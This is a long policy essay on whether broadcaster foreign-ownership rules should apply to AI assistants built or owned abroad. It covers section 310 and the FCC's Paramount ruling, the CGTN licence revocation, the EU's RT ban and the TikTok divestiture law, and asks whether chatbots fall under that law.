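# Should rules on foreign ownership of broadcasters extend to AI assistants?

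## The proposal and the distinctions it depends on

Many countries limit how much of a television or radio broadcaster foreigners may own, reasoning that whoever owns a station can shape what the public hears. People now also turn to AI assistants such as ChatGPT or the DeepSeek app, which answer questions and do tasks in conversation. Most of the world's users have an assistant made by a foreign company. The question is whether the reasoning behind the broadcasting limits also justifies restricting assistants that foreigners build or own, and whether such a restriction would work.

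In the United States, foreign ownership rules treat broadcasters and AI companies very differently. A broadcaster's parent company needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before foreigners hold more than 25% of its shares or votes. In April 2026 Paramount, which owns the CBS network and operates 28 television stations, asked for that approval so that three Gulf state funds could help pay for its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. The FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026) lists planned stakes of 15.1% for Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, 12.8% for an Abu Dhabi government fund and 10.6% for the Qatar Investment Authority. Other foreign holders bring the total to 49.5%, according to TV Technology's *Paramount Will be 49.5% Foreign Owned After WBD Merger*. The FCC invited public comment, said it would ask other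 federal agencies about national security, and granted the request in September, as Grantham-Philips reported in *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds* (2026). The merger still awaits an antitrust trial.

In July 2026, while that request was pending, the Chinese startup Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3. People in the United States downloaded the Kimi app about 86,000 times in the following week, according to an estimate from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited in ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). Moonshot needed no comparable approval, because the 25% rule covers companies that control holders of certain radio licences, and a chat app needs no such licence. As of November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), US officials had still not restricted Chinese AI companies,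 although a federal order had required civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems.

Outside the United States, the foreign assistant is usually American. ChatGPT was still the most popular assistant worldwide in June 2026, though its share had fallen below half, according to TechNews' *研調：ChatGPT 全球市占跌破 50% 仍為最受歡迎 AI 助理* (2026), which also draws on Sensor Tower. The other assistants its users were trying, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, are American too. A regulator in Brazil or France who adopted the American reasoning would apply it mostly to companies in California.

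### How a foreign-built model reaches a user

Eighty-six thousand downloads is a small audience compared with a national television network's, but a model can also reach people in ways that are harder to see than an app.

A model is the trained system that produces an assistant's answers. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The assistant is the product built around the model: the app, the company's standing instructions to the model, and often a web search tool and some filters. Many products can use the same model. Some developers keep their weights private, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

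The simplest way for an assistant to reach users is through the developer's own app. Moonshot trains Kimi, runs the service and puts its own name on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer can change the assistant's instructions at any time, and the user at least knows whose product it is.

A second route is a paid interface for programmers, usually called an API. A programmer at another company writes software that sends a customer's text to the developer's servers and displays the reply, perhaps under a different brand. The developer charges by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Much of the appeal of the Chinese models is their price. Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that he could pay "a handful of cents" per million tokens of output where the alternatives cost $30 to $50.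 AsiaOne reported that the three most used models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter counts only the tokens that pass through its own marketplace, so its ranking is a poor guide to how many people read the results.

With open weights, a domestic company can run the service without the developer's involvement. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Airbnb told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that it runs its few Chinese models "only through approved US-based service providers" and relies overwhelmingly on American models. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed federal regulations. Two committees of the House of Representatives are investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In a letter to the delivery company DoorDash, included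 in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), their chairmen acknowledge the advantages of this practice, including lower costs, greater customization and less reliance on a small number of proprietary suppliers.

The last route is a derivative model, which a company makes by training or altering someone else's model and then releases under a new name. One example is Composer 2, the model in the American coding tool Cursor. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes how Cursor's team took the open weights of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, and continued training it on data heavy in computer code. They then trained it in realistic Cursor sessions using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The name Composer does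 not indicate that the model is based on Moonshot's. After the connection was reported, Moonshot posted congratulations, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

The line between running a model and deriving a new one from it is blurry. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the news agency, also uses Qwen on its own infrastructure, but it told its own reporters that it had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for "safety, accuracy and neutrality". How far such retraining removes what the first developer put in is an empirical question that can't be answered from the label "Chinese model".

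### Ownership, control, origin and hosting

An assistant can be "foreign" in at least four ways. Foreign ownership means that foreign persons, companies or governments hold shares or votes in the company that provides the assistant. Foreign control means that a foreign person or state can decide what that company does, whether or not they hold shares. Origin is the country where the model was developed, regardless of who now owns or runs the product built on it. Hosting refers to where the computers running the assistant are located and who operates them.

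The four are separate in the case of Composer 2. The underlying model originated in China. Anysphere, an American company that SpaceX has since bought, did the further training and decides how the product behaves. Fireworks, another American company, owned the hosting platform. Little in this arrangement would count as Chinese under a rule about shareholders, but the underlying model would under a rule about origin.

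Ownership and control can be separate in a broadcaster too. The three Gulf funds would hold 38.5% of the equity in Paramount's parent company but none of the votes. The Ellison family and the investment firm RedBird hold all the voting shares, with the family in the majority. David Brown, who heads the FCC division that handled the request, accepted Paramount's assurance that the funds would have no influence on how its stations are run, "let alone control". Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democratic member, replied that an investment of this size "secures influence over what gets said and made", as Grantham-Philips reported. They disagree about whether a large shareholder needs votes to have influence, and the same question would arise for any AI company with a foreign investor.

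A state can also have power over a company without holding any shares in it. Butterfly Effect, the startup behind the AI agent Manus, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and became a Singapore company in 2025. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities ordered the deal reversed on national security grounds, and in August 2026 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The Chinese government was able to veto the company's ownership even after the move to Singapore and the sale to an American buyer, but that is a weaker power than dictating what the product tells its users.

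American rule-makers have started to use this wider notion of control. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a January 2026 FCC rule requires many of the companies the agency regulates to report whether a foreign adversary (a country that US law names as hostile for a given purpose) owns them, controls them or has them under its "jurisdiction or direction". The jurisdiction test reaches furthest, because a company like Moonshot would have to obey Chinese law even if American investors held all its shares. The House chairmen use similar words in expressing concern about dependence on "entities subject to PRC jurisdiction".

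Other proposals start from where a model was developed. A bill from John Moolenaar, one of those chairmen, and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi would have a federal council list the AI models developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would bar federal agencies from using them without an exemption. ThePrint reported that a model could be removed from the list on proof that no foreign adversary controls or influences it. In that account, shareholding plays no part in either listing or removal.

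Hosting also matters because whoever operates the servers can usually read what users type. The federal order against DeepSeek cites the company's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities might gain access to American data, as Chan reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026). Moving a model to American servers addresses much of that worry, but it does not change the weights or whatever tendencies the model learned in training. Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

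### State influence and private influence

If an assistant gives a slanted account of a government's record, the slant could have several causes. A rule that addresses one cause may do nothing about another.

Direct state influence means that a government shapes a model's answers through law or pressure on its developer. It might pass a law on what chatbots may say, or an official might call the chief executive. A state fund that used its shareholding to pressure managers would also count.

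Indirect state influence works through the text that a model learns from or retrieves, and it requires no power over the developer. A government that censors its own press or floods the web with its own material changes the text available in its language, which in turn affects models trained on that text, even those built abroad. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* describes a study that found American-built models vulnerable to this influence when they learn from government-influenced text in languages other than English.

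A private owner, foreign or domestic, may also want an assistant to favour certain politics or products without any government's involvement. The Ellison family's control of CBS is a domestic example, and the 25% rule does not apply to it because the family are US citizens. The statute adds together the stakes of "aliens, their representatives", foreign governments and foreign corporations, so a Canadian businessman's holding counts towards the same total as a Saudi state fund's. In practice, these kinds of influence can also overlap, since a government may put pressure on an unwilling private owner.

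### The argument in five premises

An ownership rule for AI assistants could follow the broadcasting benchmark and require approval once the foreign share in a company that offers an assistant passes some percentage. Or it could follow the 2024 US law on TikTok, which required the app's Chinese owner to give up control through a forced sale, called a divestiture, or face a ban. The case for either form needs the same five premises, which apply whether the foreign owner is Chinese, as in the US debate, or American, as may well be the concern in Brazil.

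1. *A state may limit foreign control of the channels that inform its public.* This is a claim about law and political principle. Its supporters can point to the broadcasting rules and the TikTok law, and in the United States to older measures as well. *Bigger than TikTok*, an article in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, places the TikTok law in a long line of American limits on speech by supposed enemies, among them the Chinese Communist Party in the 1950s and the Palestine Liberation Organization three decades later.

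2. *AI assistants are such channels.* People plainly do ask assistants about public affairs, but the premise asserts more than that. It holds that an assistant resembles a broadcaster in the respects that justify limiting foreign ownership of broadcasters, whatever a given country takes those to be.

3. *Foreign control changes what assistants say, and this matters to users.* There are two claims in this premise. Evidence for the first comes from comparing the answers of models whose developers work under different governments. Evidence for the second has to come from the people who read the answers, because a distortion that nobody meets or believes does little harm.

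4. *An ownership limit would reduce that influence.* With this premise the argument passes from control to ownership. It supposes that shareholding is a good enough handle on control, and that enough of the influence reaches users by routes on which a rule about shareholders has some grip.

5. *The cost to speech and trade is acceptable, and no milder measure would do.* Users who lose an assistant bear some of the cost, as do companies that had built on it and exporters in any country that meets retaliation. The second half of the premise calls for a comparison with lighter rules. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering one of these, AsiaOne reported: companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, and could go on using them.

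## Limits on foreign shareholding in broadcasters

In the United States, section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934 sets the limits. It governs who may hold a licence to transmit by radio. This includes television stations, because they broadcast on radio frequencies that the government assigns.

### What section 310 restricts

The strictest rule applies to foreign governments. The official text, GovInfo's *License ownership restrictions*, prohibits station licences for "any foreign government or the representative thereof" and gives the FCC no power to make exceptions.

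The law also denies broadcast licences to foreign citizens and to companies organised abroad. Foreigners can own up to 20% of the stock of an American company that holds a licence. If another American company controls the licence holder, foreigners can own up to 25% of that parent, and the FCC can approve a higher share, up to 100%.

Suppose a Canadian investor wants 40% of a television station in Ohio. If she buys 40% of the company that holds the licence, she breaks the 20% limit. If she instead buys 40% of an American holding company that owns the whole station, she exceeds a benchmark, but the FCC may allow it. Her economic stake in the station is the same either way. In 2012 the FCC agreed to stop applying the 20% limit to some telecommunications carriers. It kept the limit for broadcasters, so large foreign investments in them are made through a parent company.

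Under the 25% rule, the FCC can refuse or revoke the licence of a company whose parent is over the limit only if it finds that "the public interest will be served by the refusal or revocation". Read literally, this allows foreign investment above 25% unless the commission objects. In practice, a broadcaster has to ask before its parent crosses 25%, and the commission then decides whether the investment would serve the public interest. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposed Paramount's request, called it a request to waive a "cap". But the FCC can approve foreign ownership of up to 100%, so the rule is closer to an approval requirement than a fixed limit.

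### From naval signals to scarce frequencies

The first American restriction is older than broadcasting. In 1912 radio was mainly a wireless telegraph, and navies depended on it. Three media scholars, Deborah Jaramillo, Rita Zajácz and Kenton Wilkinson, recount the history in UCSD MacroLab's *Foreign Ownership & the FCC*. The US Navy suspected that foreign-owned wireless stations on American soil acted for their home governments. It feared that in a war their operators would sabotage transmitters and pass on useful information. The most important company was Marconi, which was British and was gaining a monopoly in transmitters.

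From 1906 to 1909, the US Navy lobbied for military control of every radio frequency in the country, according to a Supreme Court brief from the TikTok litigation that the Liberty Justice Center (2024) published. Congress refused, but the Radio Act of 1912 restricted licences for foreigners and let the government seize stations in wartime, which it did in the First World War.

The three scholars say the 1912 restriction helped the Navy weaken Marconi, and with it Britain's hold on international communications. After the war the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) replaced Marconi's American company, and the Navy removed what remained of the British firm from RCA. This was industrial policy as much as defence, since there was hardly any programming yet for a foreign owner to slant.

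By 1927 commercial stations had multiplied and were competing for frequencies. The Radio Act of that year established what an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes as an unprecedented level of federal control over a communications medium. Congress kept the 1912 restrictions and added the 20% limit on foreign stockholding. Its motive is disputed. The Nation (2025) attributes the law to fear that foreign adversaries might use radio to influence American policy, while the Supreme Court brief puts more weight on the small number of frequencies and on a worry that foreign owners might dominate the industry. Foreigners then used holding companies to get round the limit. Congress closed this loophole in the Communications Act of 1934, which is why the present law applies to the parent company as well as the licence holder.

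Broadcast frequencies are physically scarce. Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same city drown each other out, so the government can license only one of them. If a foreign company gets that licence, no American company can have it. The brief contrasts this with apps, since one company's app does not stop others from offering their own.

American courts long used scarcity to explain why the government could regulate broadcasters more tightly than newspapers. *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector* argues that scarcity was never the whole explanation. On this account, a licence is a valuable legal entitlement to which the state may attach public duties, such as the old Fairness Doctrine's requirement that stations air contrasting views on public issues. If that is right, the argument for regulating broadcasters can survive an abundance of channels, but it still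 depends on the state having given the company something.

### Sitaraman's long tradition and the reply to it

Broadcasting is one of several industries in which the United States has limited foreign ownership or control. In *The Regulation of Foreign Platforms*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argues that such limits are nearly as old as the country. Alexander Hamilton's financial plan restricted foreign control of the first national bank, and Congress did the same in the banking acts of 1863 and 1864. Similar rules followed for undersea cables, broadcasting, airlines and nuclear power. Sitaraman wrote the article after President Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat, when many commentators treated restrictions on foreign technology companies as a break with American practice.

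Sitaraman calls all of these businesses platforms. They are often natural monopolies, or other businesses depend on them, or they become more useful as more people join. Their owners also gain political power. He argues that lawmakers have therefore almost always treated them differently from firms that sell ordinary goods.

He also finds that Congress usually made rules for a whole sector instead of judging companies one at a time, and that foreign firms usually needed a licence or charter before they could start. Sometimes their entry depended on whether their home country admitted American firms. Many policymakers saw the separation of ownership from control as an advantage in these sectors, because it let foreigners invest without giving orders. Company law usually treats that separation as a problem, because managers may neglect the shareholders whose money they are using.

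The federal appeals court that upheld the TikTok law relied on much the same history, and the Supreme Court brief responded to its reasoning. According to the brief, the precedents concern only radio frequencies, and Congress was thinking in 1912 of "alien activities against the U.S. Government during wartime", such as using radio to coordinate an attack. The brief cites a 1958 case, *Noe v. FCC*, in which a federal court reviewed the legislative history of the 1927 act and rejected the argument that section 310 was meant to block foreign influence on what stations broadcast. The brief adds that American policy outside radio licensing has favoured open access to foreign content.

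The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sitaraman establishes that Congress has restricted foreign owners since the 1790s, and the brief disputes what Congress was trying to prevent in one sector. The breadth of Sitaraman's list even supports the brief a little, because fear of foreign ideas doesn't explain the limits on foreign ownership of nuclear reactors. A hostile owner of a bank, an airline or a reactor could interrupt or misuse something the country depends on, even without publishing anything. Using this tradition to support a rule about slanted answers therefore requires a further argument about speech.

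The brief is a piece of advocacy, and *The Nation*'s account of the 1927 act supports the opposite view. But Jaramillo, Zajácz and Wilkinson, who do not object to ownership limits, also write that the restrictions historically had "very little to do with unwanted influence from abroad". They then oppose the Paramount deal largely because of such influence. Their position is consistent, since a law can outlive its first purpose and acquire another. However, the rule's age does not justify the newer purpose, which has to be defended on its merits.

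### How the FCC reviews a request

A listed broadcaster may not know exactly how much of its stock is foreign-owned, because its shares change hands every day, often between funds that other funds own. In 2016 the FCC changed how these companies count their foreign shareholders. It also extended its review procedure for telecommunications carriers to broadcasters, with some exceptions.

In January 2026, the commission adopted an order that mostly wrote existing practice into its rules. All three commissioners approved it, including Anna Gomez, who later condemned the Paramount ruling. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) said it wanted to shorten reviews and make requirements clearer for investors while keeping its security checks.

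A broadcaster starts the review by filing a petition before its ownership changes. It must first identify the company whose foreign ownership will be measured. Under the FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies for Broadcast, Common Carrier and Aeronautical Radio* (2026), this is the first American company up the ownership chain that controls the station but holds no broadcast licence itself. Some petitioners had been starting further up the chain, where foreign money first came in, which can produce a different foreign percentage.

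The broadcaster then adds up all the foreign holdings and asks for specific approval of each foreign investor with more than 5% of the shares or votes, or more than 10% for certain institutions. It can also ask for advance approval, which lets a named investor buy more later without a new petition. An investor without control can get advance approval for at most 49.99%. A company that crosses a benchmark because of a change it could not foresee or control can file a late petition and expect no penalty. Until January, only listed companies had that protection, but the new order extends it to private ones.

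The FCC sometimes deems an investor to have votes that it doesn't hold. For example, a foreign fund might invest in an American parent company through a partnership. If the partnership agreement keeps the fund out of the business in the way the rules require, the FCC deems the fund to have votes in proportion to its equity. Otherwise, the FCC may credit it with all the partnership's votes. According to the order, this measures "foreign influence" separately from actual decision-making power. The rules therefore allow for the possibility that an investor without votes has some influence. But the deemed figure only determines which investors need approval, and doesn't affect whether they get it.

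The FCC also sends the petition to executive branch agencies. *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the public interest test covers national security, law enforcement, foreign policy and trade policy. The slant of a station's news is not a separate factor, though a reviewer could consider it under national security. Jaramillo, Zajácz and Wilkinson complain that the January order describes the benefits of foreign investment in terms of jobs and wealth and leaves out audiences and the variety of programmes.

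Requests to exceed 25% foreign ownership are fairly ordinary. Eleven days after the FCC invited comments on Paramount's petition, it invited comments on another broadcaster's petition in *Connoisseur Media Holdco, Inc. Seeks Foreign Ownership Ruling Pursuant to Section 310(b)(4)* (2026). Paramount stood out because its investors were governments and its stations belonged to a national network.

### The Paramount ruling

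The foreign holdings in Paramount's petition, and the ceilings that the FCC approved in September 2026, were as follows.

| Foreign investor | Planned equity | Actual votes | Approved ceiling on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | 15.1% | 0% | 20% |
| L'imad (Abu Dhabi) | 12.8% | 0% | 20% |
| Qatar Investment Authority | 10.6% | 0% | 20% |
| All foreign investors together | about 49.5% | 0% | 100% |

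Foreign shareholders other than the Gulf funds hold about 11 percentage points of the 49.5%, though some critics, including the three media scholars, attribute all of it to the funds.

The funds are arms of foreign governments, which may never hold a licence. That bar does not apply to the funds because they own no part of a licence directly. Subsidiaries of Paramount Global hold the licences, Paramount Skydance owns all of Paramount Global, and the funds were to hold non-voting shares in Paramount Skydance.

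The 100% ceiling drew much of the criticism. Manfredi (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Foreign Investment* that the ruling found it "in the public interest" to permit indirect foreign equity up to that level. TV Technology reported that Paramount had said it needed the flexibility because holdings in a listed company fluctuate and because it might take on more investors later. Critics thought this went well beyond the deal at hand. In a letter, Senator Schiff's office (2026) objected that the petition sought "far more than approval for the 49.5 percent". The individual ceilings also matter. If each of the three Gulf funds raised its stake to its 20% limit, together they would own 60% of the equity without needing new approval.

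David Brown of the FCC accepted Paramount's assurance that the funds would have no influence on its stations. He also reasoned that more capital for the company would strengthen the broadcast industry. According to the FCC's notice, Paramount had made this argument in its petition, saying that it was investing in its stations' newsgathering and in free local news online, and that foreign money would let it do more while audiences for traditional television declined.

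Gomez had asked for much more before the commission decided. In a statement that the FCC (2026) released in May, she wanted the investment agreements made public and the national security agencies consulted. She also brought up Tencent, a technology company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent had left the deal in 2025 when its participation risked triggering a review by the committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, but according to press reports it was discussing an investment again by spring 2026. When the ruling came, Gomez objected that the FCC had let staff issue it without a vote of the commissioners.

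A group of Democratic senators, whom Jaramillo, Zajácz and Wilkinson quote, argued that an investor without votes could still affect what a company broadcasts through rights to information, contract conditions, deals to supply or license programmes, and the leverage that comes with a large investment. The funds committed $24 billion between them. Representative Sam Liccardo (2026) argued more from principle, telling the FCC that the airwaves belong to the American people, "not foreign regimes".

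*Paramount Deal Doesn't Trigger Foreign Ownership Concerns* (2026) offers the best reply to the concern that foreign shareholders make reporters avoid certain stories. It argues that if they did, they would do so at 20% ownership as well as at 40%, and that any outside financier with other businesses to protect would do the same. It adds that there is no evidence of such an effect.

Nothing changes in a newsroom when the foreign share passes 25%, so the threshold makes more sense as a trigger for scrutiny than as an estimate of harm. The lack of evidence of influence is only limited reassurance, because a story that an editor decides not to commission rarely leaves a record. A government has more to lose from hostile coverage than most investors, which is a reason to consider who the investor is as well as the size of the stake. The critics have described how an investor might influence coverage,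 but they can't yet show that this has happened. The deal is too recent for either side to have much of a record to cite.

ABC News' *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant* (2026) reported on 6 October that the merger had closed. The combined company is called Skydance, according to Fischer's *Paramount closes historic $110B deal for Warner Bros. Discovery to create Skydance* (2026). Twelve states had sued to stop the merger on antitrust grounds, with a trial set for March 2027, but Paramount settled with state attorneys general within a week of the FCC ruling. Gomez said the settlement did "nothing to resolve" the foreign ownership question, according to Talkers' *FCC's Gomez Criticizes Paramount Settlement* (2026).

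A refusal by the FCC might have changed little. Grantham-Philips noted that the merger could have gone ahead without the Gulf money if the Ellisons and RedBird had paid more themselves. The FCC was involved only because Paramount owned CBS and its stations. CNN, the channel that most worried many of the critics, is a cable network and needs no broadcast licence. If the same three funds had bought the same shares in CNN's old parent, which had no broadcast stations, section 310 would not have applied.

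### Caps in Japan, Canada and Australia

Other democracies set different limits. Under Japan's Radio Act, a terrestrial broadcaster becomes ineligible for a licence once foreigners hold a fifth of its votes, and Japan has no counterpart to the FCC's public interest approval. A listed broadcaster can't choose who buys its shares, so the Broadcasting Act lets it refuse to enter further foreign buyers in its shareholder register. Those buyers own their shares but can't vote them.

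Canada's rule comes from a standing cabinet direction to its broadcasting regulator. Canadians must hold at least 80% of the votes in a licensed company and two-thirds of the votes in its parent. The regulator must also refuse a licence to a company that foreigners control by other means, such as contracts or loans.

Canada and the United States both limit the share of votes that foreigners can hold in a broadcaster. Paramount's foreign investors have no votes, so they would have been within the voting limits in either country, though in Canada they might still have failed the wider test of control. The American benchmark also counts equity, so it covers more investments, but the FCC can approve those that exceed it.

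Australia used to limit any one foreign investor to 15% of a commercial television company and all foreign investors together to 20%. Parliament repealed those limits in 2006, leaving the matter to the government's general screening of foreign investment. The repeal allowed CBS, the American network whose foreign shareholders caused alarm in Washington, to buy Australia's Network Ten in 2017.

These rules give real but narrow support to the first premise, that a state may limit foreign control of the channels that inform its public. The limits are well established in several democracies, and they are conditions on a licence that the state grants. In the United States the regulator can relax the 25% condition entirely, as it did for Paramount. Even a refusal restricts only who may own a station. The station can still buy foreign programmes and interview foreign officials, although it may have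 to label material sponsored by a foreign government. A legislature that wanted foreign investors in an AI company to seek approval, or to give up their votes, could cite section 310 as a model. The section is a much weaker model for a law that would take an assistant away from its existing users because of what it tells them.

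## Measures against media that a foreign state controls

Section 310 limits foreign shareholdings, regardless of which foreign investor holds them. Other rules depend on who directs the content. Authorities have used such rules against a Chinese news channel in Britain, two Russian outlets in the European Union and TikTok in the United States.

### CGTN and the question of who edits

China Global Television Network (CGTN) is an English-language news channel that belongs to Chinese state television. Star China Media held its British licence. British law requires a channel's licence holder to have "general control" over which programmes it carries. In February 2020 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders complained to the regulator, Ofcom, about who really controlled CGTN.

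Ofcom found, in its *Notice of revocation of Licence Number TLCS000575 held by Star China Media*, that Star China Media had no part in choosing or scheduling programmes and only retransmitted a finished channel. None of the people who ran the channel seemed to work for Star China Media. An editorial board staffed mainly by a different company, CGTN Corporation, made the final decisions on programmes. Neither company disputed this, and in September 2020 CGTN Corporation applied to take over the licence.

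The application also conflicted with a British law that bars any body "whose objects are wholly or mainly of a political nature" from holding a broadcasting licence. The bar extends to companies that such a body controls or in which it holds more than 5%. CGTN Corporation's only shareholder was China Central Television, and Ofcom concluded that the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled that broadcaster. CGTN Corporation replied that its parent had much the same status as the BBC or Japan's NHK, but it declined to supply the further information Ofcom wanted. Ofcom revoked the licence in February 2021.

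The comparison with the BBC fails because British law allows state-funded organisations to hold licences, as Ofcom (2021) pointed out on the day of the decision. The law would also disqualify a British political party, so it isn't aimed at foreigners. CGTN lost its licence because of who ran it, although Ofcom had separately found that its coverage of the Hong Kong protests broke impartiality rules. Ofcom still treated the revocation as a significant interference with the free expression of the broadcaster and its audience, and it gave the companies about ten months to put things right.

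The decision had a limited effect. A Council of Europe treaty lets a channel under one member country's jurisdiction broadcast in the others. According to The Standard's *Maneuver allows Chinese network to skirt Brit ban*, CGTN asked the French regulator to recognise that it fell under French jurisdiction, which depended on technical criteria. By 6 March the channel was back on a German cable network, DW reported in *China's CGTN returns to German TV screens* (2021). Ofcom acknowledged that CGTN could return to Britain on the same basis, according to the television news site RXTV.

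Ofcom's question about editorial control works quite well for AI assistants. A company that puts its own brand on an app and sends every message to Moonshot's servers is roughly in Star China Media's position. One that downloads the weights, retrains the model and writes its instructions looks more like an editor, although it did not choose the original training data. The bar on political bodies fits less well. Moonshot is a private company, and a duty to obey Chinese law is not the same as control by the Communist Party, so a regulator applying the British rule would have to prove that the party controls the company.

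### The EU ban on RT and Sputnik

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council of the EU banned the distribution of the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik. The ban applied to cable and satellite operators, internet providers, video platforms and apps, so it reached beyond licensed television. The Council said it acted because the Russian leadership permanently controlled the outlets, directly or indirectly, and used them for propaganda in support of the war.

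RT's French subsidiary sued, and in *RT France v Council* (July 2022) the EU's General Court accepted that the ban limited free expression but found the limit lawful. The court held that the ban left the essence of the right intact, because it was temporary and reversible and RT France could still do research and interviews in the EU and make programmes for audiences elsewhere. The ban also served the legitimate aims of protecting public order and security in the EU from a propaganda campaign and putting pressure on Russia to end its aggression. The judges thought that milder steps, such as an on-screen warning, would not have worked as well.

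The case against RT France rested only partly on Russian state control. The court also examined the channel's broadcasts and found that it had supported Russia's policy before the invasion and justified the invasion once it began. A government that wanted to ban an AI assistant on the same reasoning would need similar evidence from the assistant's answers, and would have to explain why the danger was comparable when there was no war. An assistant that leaves out the Tiananmen massacre misleads its users, but it poses less danger than a channel that defends an ongoing invasion.

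### How the TikTok law works

The American approach does not require an inquiry into editors or a record of broadcasts. Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA) in April 2024 as part of *Public Law 118-50*, which also included military aid for Ukraine and Israel. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417* presented the act as filling a gap, because the country had restricted foreign ownership of "media outlets" and broadcast licences for over a century but had no rule for a technology application under an adversary's control. The claim about media outlets is too broad, because section 310 has never stopped a foreigner from buying a newspaper or a cable channel.

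PAFACA regulates intermediaries and does not penalize individual users. It bars app stores from distributing or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States, and bars companies from hosting one there for American users. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user who gets access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a single app store could in theory have owed $850 billion.

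The act names ByteDance and TikTok and covers any app that either company operates, directly or through subsidiaries. It also covers another company's app if a foreign adversary controls the company, the company fits the act's definition of a "covered company", and the President determines that the app is a significant threat to national security.

The full definitions are in the U.S. Code, in a note to *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024). A foreign adversary controls a company if any one of these is true:

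- The company has its domicile, headquarters or main place of business in an adversary country, or that country's law governs its incorporation.
- Persons based in adversary countries together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly.
- Such persons, or a company in which they own 20%, can direct or control it.

The 20% threshold counts only stakes held by owners from countries on the list of adversaries, while the FCC's 25% benchmark counts all foreign owners. The Saudi, Emirati and Qatari stakes in Paramount would not count toward the 20%, because none of those countries is on the list. The percentage is irrelevant for a company headquartered in China, such as ByteDance.

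Before designating an app under the general route, the President must publish a notice and then, at least 30 days before the designation, a report to Congress. The report must describe the specific security concern and the assets the owner would have to sell. The prohibition begins 270 days after the designation, so at least 300 days pass between the report and the ban. The President can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale is well advanced and binding agreements are in place. Any challenge to the designation must be filed within 90 days, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear it.

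The owner can avoid or end the prohibition through a "qualified divestiture". The President must determine that the sale leaves the app free of adversary control and rules out "any operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates in the adversary country. The act's two examples of forbidden ties are cooperation in running a content recommendation algorithm and an agreement to share data. Congress evidently saw that a change of shareholders might leave the old owner's influence in place.

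### Whether the act covers a chatbot

ByteDance makes Doubao, one of the most popular AI assistants in China. If ByteDance offered Doubao to Americans, the act would apply because it names ByteDance, regardless of what the app did or how few people used it.

The government can reach every other Chinese assistant only through the general route. Moonshot and DeepSeek meet the control test because they are headquartered in China. Manus would have been a harder case after it became a Singapore company. The government would have needed to show that persons in China still held 20% of it or could direct it. Beijing's success in undoing the sale to Meta would have been some evidence that they could direct it.

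An app's operator is a covered company only if it meets all four clauses of the definition. The first requires that the app let a user create an account "to generate, share, and view" text, images or similar content. Assistants generally offer accounts, and users generate text whenever they type a question. Whether they share it is less certain, because text typed in a plain chat goes only to the company's computers.

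Second, the app must have had more than a million monthly active users in at least two of the previous three months. This clause doesn't specify where those users live, whereas the act's penalty clauses refer to users "within the land or maritime borders of the United States". The natural reading is that users worldwide count. On that reading, Kimi's 86,000 American downloads in a week would matter much less than its audience in China.

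The third and fourth clauses make the definition hard to apply to AI assistants. They require that the app enable at least one user to generate or distribute content that other users can view, and at least one user to view content "generated by other users". The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications* (2024), summarises this as an app that lets users share content with each other. TikTok fits that description. In an ordinary conversation with an assistant, one person writes, a model answers and nobody else sees the result. An app that did only this would fall outside the definition, regardless of its number of users or the content of its answers.

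Few assistants do only this. Many let a user create a link through which other people can read a conversation. The user clearly generated the questions in a shared conversation, but who generated the answers is debatable, since a model composed them at the user's request. However, a user who only distributes content satisfies the third clause, and the questions alone should be enough for the fourth. The clauses need only "1 or more users", so it shouldn't matter that most people never share anything. An assistant with shared links therefore probably qualifies under the text.

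A company could answer that this reading is too broad. Almost any modern software has a share button, including word processors and photo editors, and Congress was plainly thinking of social media. A court might therefore require that sharing be a real part of the service. But Congress exempted apps whose "primary purpose" is posting product, business or travel reviews, and it did not use the same phrase to limit the main definition to apps whose primary purpose is sharing.

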